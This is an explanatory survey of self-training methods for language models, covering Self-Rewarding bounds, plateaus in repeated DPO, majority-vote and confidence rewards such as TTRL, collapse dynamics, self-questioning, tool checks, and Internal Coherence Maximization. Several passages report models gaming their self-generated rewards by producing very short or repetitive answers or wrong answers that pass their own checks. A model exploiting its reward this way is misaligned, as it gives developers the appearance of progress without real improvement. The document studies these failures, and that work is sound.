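$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p_t(y_t^* \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*$ is the model's most likely answer to the prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. If the model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, the condition number is 2, and if that probability is 0.01, the condition number is 100. A high condition number means that the model spreads its probability over many answers.

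The result for a single update is a lower bound on failure, where failure means that the model gives its favourite answer a probability of at most one half. For some hard problems, whatever algorithm the developer uses on $n$ samples, the share of prompts on which the updated model fails is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose between. The threshold of one half matters for greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. If the favourite answer has probability 0.4 and two others have 0.3 each but share a first word, greedy decoding picks that word and misses the favourite.

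For $T$ updates, the theorem gives an upper bound. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of $1 - \delta$ or less is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples in each round, $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its most likely answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the next most likely. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. According to the paper, repetition overcomes a poor starting model, after which performance depends mainly on the sample size.

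The definitions weaken that conclusion. Since $c$ covers every round, including the starting model, each inverse probability averaged in $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, so $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ is at most $1/\sqrt{c}$. The term that fades was therefore never the larger of the two, and a diffuse starting model keeps the other term high no matter how many rounds follow.

The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

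- The reward is the model's own log-probability, and training fits the differences between rewards.
- Each round draws $n$ new pairs from the current model, and $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.
- The best model under the training objective is among those that training can reach.
- Both $c$ and $\gamma$ are above zero, so every prompt has a single favourite answer with a clear lead.

A judge prompted to score answers doesn't meet the first of these assumptions. It can score an answer low even when the model gives it a high probability, and the ordinary DPO in Self-Rewarding doesn't fit the differences between scores. The last assumption is formally easy to satisfy, but long answers can have extremely small probabilities. If every token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 1.4 billion, and $n$ would have to be in the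 billions for the bound to rule anything out. Two good answers that differ by one synonym can bring $\gamma$ close to zero, which inflates the bound further.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the model's confidence in its top answer, not whether that answer is correct, so the model that ended up 96% sure of "go by the smell" counts as a success.

### Where longer runs level off

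Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that the gains stop after a few rounds. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended Self-Rewarding to four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B. By the end, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's quality scores for the preferred and rejected answers had shrunk to a ninth of its original size. In the rice example, all four answers would now give a number of days, with none explaining how to cook rice, and the preferred and rejected answers would differ mainly in wording. When the two answers are nearly the same, DPO's upward push on one and downward push on the other almost cancel.

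Their analysis proves that the update shrinks to zero as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge. By itself, a vanishing update would stop the model from changing, so it explains a plateau better than a decline. To address this, they take rejected answers from the original model when those score lower, and preferred answers from a temporary model trained one step ahead. After two rounds, this method reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for Self-Rewarding with similar compute. They also tested fine-tuning on the model's highest-rated answers, without pairs. That model's length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% before self-training to 9.0% and 9.6% in the first two rounds, then fell to 8.8% and 6.6% in the next two.

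Other methods peak about as early. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary repeated DPO reached a win rate of 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. With a weighted blend of earlier models as the reference, the win rate kept rising, to 38.8% in the third round. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite mathematical proofs, got most of its improvement in two or three rounds. *EvoCoT* (2025), a reinforcement learning method, levelled off after one or two rounds.

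The longest runs are in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran six methods for 15 rounds each on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined with all six, including STaR, which fine-tunes on reasoning that led to a correct answer, and R-Diverse, a self-play method designed to preserve variety. R-Diverse had improved steadily for five rounds in its own paper (*R-Diverse*, 2026), so five rounds of improvement don't rule out a later decline.

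The most detailed count of diversity in these runs comes from a loop that used majority votes as its reward. The loop's best round was the fourth. By the fifteenth, the average number of different correct solutions per problem had fallen from 2.6 to 1.4, and accuracy from 43.0% to 28.9%. Wu and colleagues had seen diversity fall while accuracy was still rising, but here both fell, possibly because training went on for longer.

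The same study proposes a way to know when to stop. After each round, a small language model trains on that round's questions and answers, and then measures how surprising it finds the next round's:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

Here $D_t$ is the data from round $t$, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average negative log-probability per token under the small model trained on $D_{t-1}$. If $C_t$ is close to zero, the new data is about as predictable as the old. With all six methods, $C_t$ dropped below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two rounds in a row below that threshold raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a point below the best version of each model. This rule needs no answer key, but $C_t$ does not measure whether the data is right, since a batch of new mistakes would also be less predictable.

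### Does outside data help?

A closed loop can be expected to lose variety even when answers are sampled at random. If each round replaces a collection of answers with $N$ random draws from it, the expected diversity (the chance that two answers picked at random differ) is multiplied by $1 - 1/N$, according to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). With four answers to a question, each round removes a quarter of the diversity. With 10,000, fifteen rounds would remove only about 0.15%. Random sampling therefore can't explain much of the loss when the collection is large, and more of it probably comes from deliberately choosing likely or high-scoring answers.

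The same paper surveys results in which keeping old data, or mixing in other data, prevents the decline. Keeping old data may not be enough if the model wrote it. When Liang and colleagues trained on the examples from all three rounds, the 72B model scored 37.5% on IFEval, below the 41.2% it reached with the newest examples alone. Using several models can also slow the decline. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports ten rounds of training with the small models OPT-125M and GPT-2. A single model trained on all the generated text did best only for the first two or three rounds. Sixteen models that each trained on a separate share of the text started out worse but improved over time.

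After the stopping point in the 15-round study, researchers added new external samples that resembled the problems the model was getting wrong, which raised average accuracy on mathematics from 53.6% to 55.7%. A fixed set of outside answers was less effective. SPIN, which trains the model in every round to prefer a reference answer to its own, was one of the six methods that declined.

The human-revised examples in *Step-On-Feet Tuning* delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and they were also a fixed set. None of these experiments compares a loop that gets new human annotation every round with an otherwise identical loop that gets none. Given the results with external samples, it is reasonable to guess that new human data would sustain the gains, but it is unknown how much a developer would need or how often.

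## What happens when agreement or confidence is the reward?

A developer who distrusts a model's verdicts can instead compute a reward from the model's samples or probabilities. An answer then scores well if the model produces it often or assigns its wording a high probability. Training on such a reward makes a model more consistent. In mathematics, it has often made models more accurate too, at least for a while.

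### Training on majority votes

Majority-vote training goes back to *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. In one of its examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses, then tips 20%. Two of three sampled solutions give a total of $108. The third leaves out the appetizer and gives $96. $108 becomes the pseudo-label by majority vote, and the model trains on the two solutions that reach it. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each question and kept every one that ended in the most frequent answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

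The method relies on a finding from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) that the more a model's samples agree, the more accurate its answers tend to be. Correct solutions to a math problem arrive at the same number, while mistakes usually scatter because there are many ways to go wrong. If the right answer turns up 40% of the time and no wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time, the most common answer across enough samples will almost always be right. Voting in this way raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% without additional training.

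Training on the votes raised accuracy again, from 74.4% to 82.1%. Both figures come from voting over several samples at test time, so this second gain is due to training. A single solution from the trained model did about as well as a vote had before training, or better. The model also improved on tasks outside its training data.

When the most common answer was wrong, it did limited damage because fewer samples usually agreed on it. Every solution that reaches the most common answer becomes a training example, so a question on which 8 of 32 samples agree contributes a quarter as many examples as one on which all 32 agree.

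### Test-time reinforcement learning

PaLM trained on one fixed set of votes. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a new vote at every training step and uses it as a reward. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions that will later test it, without their answers. For each question the model samples $N$ solutions, and a script extracts their final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and finds the most frequent one, $\hat{a}$. The reward is

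$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The training algorithm, GRPO, adjusts each reward by subtracting the mean of the rewards for the same question and dividing by their standard deviation. If five of eight solutions to Stefan's problem give $108, the mean reward is 0.625. Each of the five gets an adjusted reward of about 0.77 and each of the other three about −1.29, so training makes the five more likely and the three less likely. If all eight agree, every adjusted reward is zero and the question has no effect.

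Zuo and colleagues ran the training separately for each test. They drew 64 samples for each vote and trained on 32 of them. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, and AIME is the harder of the two. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were right before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
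| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo, instruction-tuned | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | Not reported |

The gains in mathematics are large, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% is about eight more problems solved. Gains on GPQA's science questions are much smaller. One likely reason is that GPQA is multiple-choice, so wrong answers are split among only a few options and one of them can more easily win the vote.

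*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of TTRL's developers, reports that a model trained on its own votes can do better than those votes. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally come from an answer key.) Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time when it voted over 1,024 samples. After TTRL, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time. The paper gives the test as AIME 2024, but 68.1% is the score that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.

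A model can become more accurate than its first votes, partly because it uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on one can improve the vote on another. The rewards can also be right when the vote is wrong. Suppose two of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer and the other six give six different wrong answers. The pseudo-label is wrong, but those six solutions still correctly receive a reward of zero. The size of the gains is less certain because the largest are in Qwen models. He and colleagues cite concerns about contamination as one reason to test other families.

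### Confidence as the reward

Majority voting needs a final answer that a script can extract and compare. It works for Stefan's bill but not for advice about rice, where two good answers rarely match word for word. Confidence rewards avoid this requirement by using the model's probabilities for each token. He and colleagues collected the formulas below from earlier papers. In them, the answer has $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution for the token at position $t$.

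| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$ | Distributions far from $U$, which treats every token as equally likely |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Low entropy $H$, meaning probability concentrated on few tokens |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | A high average log-probability for the chosen tokens |
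| Probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | A high probability for the answer as a whole |

Length affects these rewards differently. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.005, so the probability reward strongly favours the short answer. The average log-probability is −0.105 for both, but a model can raise it by padding the answer with predictable tokens. Adding 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, to the 50-token answer raises its average to −0.058 without improving its content.

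### How the reward sharpens the model

He and colleagues use the formula given earlier for the best possible model under the RLHF objective to work out where majority-vote training leads. Since the reward is 1 for solutions that reach the majority answer and 0 for the rest, the first group's probabilities grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling and the others stay as they were. If the majority answer has total probability $p$, a full update changes it to

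$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose the model makes the appetizer mistake often, so that it answers $96 with probability 0.40, $108 with probability 0.35 and something else with probability 0.25. Let $\beta = 1$.

| Full updates | $96 (wrong) | $108 (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
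| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The right answer starts only five percentage points behind, but after three updates its probability is close to zero. If the starting probabilities of $96 and $108 were swapped, the same updates would raise the right answer's probability to 0.93. This effect is called sharpening, and it helps only when the right answer starts ahead.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1. In the limit, the solutions that reach that answer keep their relative probabilities from the original model, so in theory, training on a single problem adds no new reasoning. The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that each update raises its probability. The appendix uses a stricter version of the second assumption, in which each update must cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to a full update.

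To test these assumptions, the researchers trained on four individual problems with 1,024 samples per vote. The initially most frequent answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the samples. It remained the most frequent throughout training and reached 98.5% to 99.8% by step 50.

Ordinary training uses far fewer samples, which makes the majority answer less stable. With the starting probabilities in the table, $108 would get more votes than $96 about 36% of the time with eight samples, compared with about 3% of the time with 1,024. When two answers are similarly likely, luck in the first few votes can therefore decide which one training reinforces.

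The theorem also gives a rate of convergence, $e^{-1/\beta}$, and the appendix shows that this holds only for full updates. If each update covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance, the remaining gap between $p$ and 1 eventually shrinks at each step by a factor of

$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$$

With $\beta = 1$, a full update leaves 37% of the gap, while an update with $\eta = 0.1$ leaves 94%. Cutting the gap to a tenth then takes about 35 updates instead of two or three. Convergence is still geometric, but slower than the theorem's headline rate. The value $\beta = 1$ is also only illustrative. He and colleagues ran most of their experiments without the penalty that $\beta$ controls, and without it a full update would reach certainty in one step.

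For the confidence rewards, the paper only sketches a proof. If more likely answers always earn higher rewards, each update makes them even more likely relative to the others. Self-certainty doesn't meet this condition because it measures how concentrated the model's distributions are, and the model can sample an unlikely token from a concentrated distribution.

### Early gains and later collapse

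He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. Each majority vote used eight sampled answers. On three competition tests, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with the correct answers. After that, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as in the 15-round majority-vote loop described earlier.

Nearly every setting the researchers tried led to the same decline. Even when they combined the choices that had made training most stable, it collapsed at about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data. Collapse came sooner with more samples per vote. Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while those with eight or fewer lasted the full pass through the data. A larger vote gives a more reliable count, but it also pushes the model more steadily towards whichever answer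 is ahead. A penalty for moving away from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

The five rewards failed in three ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly and did not collapse within one training pass. The probability reward made answers very short. The two entropy rewards led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. These failures match what the reward formulas favour. Dividing by length would prevent the very short answers but still allow repetition.

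Whether and when training collapsed depended heavily on the starting model. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7B version, so larger models were not always more stable.

He et al. suggest using how long a model takes to collapse to predict whether it will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on correct answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from an answer key. A developer without a key would need another way to detect collapse.

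### Sharpening one problem at a time

Averages over thousands of problems can't show whether the early gains come from corrected mistakes or from greater confidence in answers that were already right. He and colleagues picked 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of the model on each, with the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became surer of its original answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the two problems where the model improved, its default answer had been wrong, but its highest-reward sample was usually right.

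A further experiment tested whether sharpening carries over to other problems. The researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. The model became surer of its mistakes on those six, but two test problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. This is limited evidence that the effect is general, because the same two problems had improved in the earlier runs. The model already leaned towards the right answer on both, so almost any training that made it more decisive might have been enough.

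He and colleagues tried the same idea with 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of 64 votes. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose, so correct labels can't explain the gains. The model may have become more decisive in general or learned to present answers in the expected format, which is how an earlier study they cite explains the first gains from confidence rewards. A comparison with random rewards would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one for this experiment.

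### Why the number of problems matters

Training on fewer problems was safer in experiments by He et al., who trained on subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps each. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They think a small set lets the model fit each problem separately without changing its behaviour much elsewhere. By one measure, the model moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. Fitting particular examples in this way is a form of memorisation, but it seems to do little harm here.

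When the researchers trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, as TTRL would, accuracy on those problems rose and then held steady, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. They recommend such test-time training as a safe application of these rewards.

The single-problem theorem can't explain why 512 problems should be worse than 128. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes the difference to problems affecting one another through shared parameters. For example, one parameter might make small whole numbers more likely as the answer to any problem. Each problem whose majority answer is a small number pushes the parameter up, and each of the others pushes it down. If the pushes don't quite cancel, all the answers shift slightly in one direction, and the next round of votes reinforces the shift. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

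Ding works this out for $N$ problems with two possible answers each. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the first answer to problem $i$, and let $z_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. Part of $z_i$ is specific to the problem, and part comes from a shared parameter whose influence has strength $\lambda$. With three samples per vote, the average push on a problem is

$$F(z_i) = p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1)$$

This is zero when the two answers are equally likely, strongest when one has a probability of about 0.79, and weak again when the model is nearly certain. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each problem then changes at the rate

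$$\dot{z}_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term is the problem's own sharpening, which slows as $N$ grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second is the shared shift, which doesn't depend on $N$ in this way. While most problems are undecided, with both answers between 0.21 and 0.79, a small shared shift grows. Adding problems keeps them undecided for longer, so the shift has more time to overturn their answers. Collapse begins at roughly

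$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the random shift that starts the process, $F^*$ is the largest value of $F$, about 0.096, and $F(a)$ is its value at the model's initial confidence. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, values invented for illustration, a model that starts 60% sure of its preferred answers collapses when trained on about 166 problems or more, while one that starts 75% sure can train on about 4,400 without collapsing. Above 79%, the simple theory predicts no collapse for any number of problems. This fits He and colleagues' finding that base models, which spread their probability more widely, collapse sooner.

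Simulations agreed with the formula, and an experiment with a small Transformer supported the mechanism, since removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But quantitative predictions for the Transformer matched the outcome no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. Nobody has yet measured $\lambda$ in a large language model, so the theory explains why a threshold exists but doesn't show that it should lie between 128 and 512. An obvious remedy, a bonus for varied answers across a batch, stopped the model from settling on one common answer, but the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered.

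### Right answers that disappear during training

Test-time training can also make a model worse at some problems in ways that its average score doesn't show. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while three models trained with TTRL. Overall, the models could solve 44.5% of problems both before and after training, learned to solve 0.7%, and got worse at 21.6%.

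The damage varied widely between models. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at 53.8% of problems and learned to solve 0.2%. The figures were 13.8% and 0.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.8% and 0.4% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B was damaged least because it already solved most of the problems reliably, which is consistent with the theory that confident models are safer.

Lin and colleagues report that early in training, a problem's majority answer often changes from one step to the next, and the right answer still wins some of the votes. Then the majority settles on one answer. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the votes were changing and 3.3% after they had settled. When the model got worse at a problem, it rarely recovered. This is the sharpening calculation with a small sample, in which any of several closely matched answers can win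 at first, and each win makes the same answer more likely to win again.

Llama's average score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% during the same training. If the right answer had almost vanished from 53.8% of the problems, the final score could hardly have exceeded about 48%, so either many of the losses were partial or the reported score comes from an earlier point in training.

Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, tracks how often each problem's majority answer changes, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. While the vote is unsettled, it reduces the reward and gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. If the vote then settles on one answer, the method skips many of the later updates on that problem. Compared with plain TTRL, it raised the average score on four tests from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct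 and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. Llama still got worse at 28.0% of problems, down from 60.2% with plain TTRL.

Other proposals try to use more of the information in the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding every answer except the most popular one, since the right answer to a hard problem is sometimes in the minority. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the votes to rule answers out. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the reliability of the vote varies from prompt to prompt, and that the field lacks a formal account of when it is reliable. These methods can protect a right answer that still gets some votes, but they cannot detect when a popular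 answer is wrong.

### Models that write their own questions

Majority voting removes the need for answers, but someone still has to supply the questions. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) has the model write the questions too, so a person supplies only a prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model acts as a proposer, which writes a problem, and as a solver, which answers it four times. The solver gets the majority-vote reward. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if at least two answers agree but not all four do, so it learns to avoid problems that are too easy or too hard.

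Chen and colleagues compared this with a reward that only checked whether the solver's answer was in the right format. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Test | Before training, % | Format reward, % | Majority-vote reward, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Linear equations | 44.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 |

Most of the gain on multiplication came from the votes, while the format reward alone produced more than two-thirds of the gain on equations. Training the proposer added little in mathematics, since a fixed proposer reached 93.4% on multiplication and 56.3% on equations. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues report the best test accuracy within 100 steps, and picking that step requires an answer key.

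An example from Chen and colleagues shows how training could reinforce a mistake. At step 20, the proposer asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver worked out that 384 ÷ 104 is about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of the samples rounded down the same way, the majority vote would reward 235. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the method corrects an error the model makes consistently.

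For programming, tests replaced the vote. The proposer wrote five test cases with each problem, and the solver's reward was the fraction that its program passed. A coding version of the same model improved from 32.0% to 39.1% accuracy on 123 competition problems. Running a program gives a definite result, unlike a vote, but the model also wrote the expected outputs, and a wrong one would penalise a correct program.

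### Checks from outside the model

Outside checks can correct a model's majority votes as well as its judgments. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such a check to TTRL. In plain TTRL, the most common answer earns the reward even when it is wrong, so its share of the votes grows. With a tool to verify solutions, the right answer can win even when fewer samples support it. For Stefan's bill, adding up the items with a calculator would support $108 over $96, whatever the model's starting probabilities.

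He and colleagues survey systems that use such checks throughout training. LADDER trains a model to find integrals, which are hard to derive but easy to test by evaluating them at a few points. Absolute Zero runs code to create and check programming problems. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, trains on problems translated into a formal language, in which a proof checker can verify every step. Because these checks don't change during training, they don't become easier to pass as the model grows more confident. They can still check the wrong thing. For example, a proof checker confirms that a formal statement has been proved, but not that it matches the original question.

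Text written by people can serve as a check too. Reinforcement pre-training, also covered in the survey, rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of an existing document. This needs no new annotation because the document already contains the right token, but the reward measures whether the prediction matches the text, not whether the text is true.

He and colleagues' own experiment is weaker evidence than calling its reward external suggests, because the model checked its own answers. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and classed the reward as external because a solution is easy to check. In their method, self-verification, a prompt has the model judge each of its solutions true or false, and that verdict is the training reward. Self-verification worked better than a confidence reward for both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base.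 The share of correct rewards fell at around step 200, as the model found wrong answers that its own checks passed. That share then recovered and stayed above half, while true accuracy kept rising.

The result also depended on the wording of the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and rose from above 60% to over 80%. A few lines of code can check a Countdown solution without error, so a developer would have no reason to rely on the model to check answers for this task.

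## Can labels chosen for coherence replace human labels?

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues published in June 2025, looks for labels that fit together across a whole dataset, whereas majority voting compares a model's answers to one question. The hope is that a base model already has concepts such as "correct" and "helpful", and that labels chosen this way will match them.

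### How ICM scores a set of labels

ICM turns every task into judging whether a claim is true. The claim can be a worked solution to a mathematics problem or a statement such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" give its judgement.

To measure how well the labels fit together, ICM hides one label at a time. It puts every other claim in the prompt with its label and reads off the probability that the model gives the hidden one. The sum of the logarithms is the mutual predictability of the dataset $D$:

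$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $D \setminus (x_i, y_i)$ is the rest of the dataset.

Mutual predictability has an easy loophole. If every claim carries the label True, the model sees a long run of Trues and confidently predicts another, whatever the claims say. ICM therefore adds simple rules about which labels contradict each other. Two solutions to the same problem can't both be right if their final answers differ, and A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is

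$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts the contradictions and $\alpha$ is a weight that starts at 50.

The penalty for contradictions is tiny compared with the weight on predictability. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so a contradiction lowers the score by 2 points, as much as a drop of 0.04 in mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

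### A search over four claims

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds the set one claim at a time:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Draw another claim, with a strong preference for unlabelled claims that share a question with a labelled one.
3. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable, given all the other labels.
4. Repair any contradiction by trying every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keeping the best.
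5. Keep the result if the score has risen. If the score has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep the result with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

In the restaurant bill example from the previous section, claim A gives the correct total of $108 and claim B gives $96, so they can't both be true. Claim C is "Three boxes of eight pencils hold 24 pencils", and claim D is "Half of 30 is 20". If the random start labels B True, C True and D False, B's label is wrong, and the three labels score −81.5.

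The search now draws claim A, and the model assigns True a higher probability than False. Labeling A True contradicts the label on B, so the repair step compares the options. Throughout, C is labeled True and D False. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Labels for A and B | Probability of A's label | B's | C's | D's | Mutual predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both True (contradictory) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −2.70 | −137.0 |
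| A True, B False | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.66 | −32.9 |
| A False, B True | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −2.55 | −127.3 |
| Both False | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −2.57 | −128.3 |

The best option keeps the new label and corrects the old one. This raises the score from −81.5 to −32.9, so the search accepts the change. Without the correction, the right label for A would have clashed with the earlier mistake and lowered the score to −137.0, and the search would have had only a 0.4% chance of accepting it.

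The temperature lets the search accept some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck. The chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 is 61% at the start and 8% after about 60 steps. When the search ends, the developer fine-tunes the base model on the labels it found.

### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues labelled about 2,000 to 2,600 claims for each of three tasks and tested the fine-tuned models on other claims. In GSM8K verification, the model judges whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is right. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer is true or a common misconception, and in Alpaca, which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. Before fine-tuning, the Llama base models were right 48% of the time on GSM8K verification, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, where guessing would give about 50% on each task.

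On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on the correct ones. On Alpaca, training on ICM's labels worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels. But each crowdworker label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four. The Alpaca result therefore shows that ICM's labels were a better guide to what people collectively prefer than one person's choice was, which doesn't mean the model understood helpfulness better than people do.

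The strongest evidence against human labels comes from the blog posts described earlier, where the model had to pick the post written by a man. With ICM's labels in its prompt, the model was 80% accurate, the same as with correct labels, while people were 60% accurate. The people's labels for the 48 training pairs were right only 53.8% of the time, so the model could learn almost nothing from them.

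The researchers worried that the results were too good to be true, so they reran the method on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. They also tested whether the models would perform well even with bad labels. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors gave clearly worse results, perhaps because ICM's errors follow the model's own understanding of the task. Starting the search with all the initial labels wrong lowered accuracy only moderately, since the search could correct them later.

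Removing the contradiction rules made little difference on TruthfulQA, but without them, the search almost always gave every claim the same label on Alpaca.

### The assistant trained without human labels

The figures below come from the June 2025 version of the paper, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku for its assistant. The later version used Claude 4 Sonnet.

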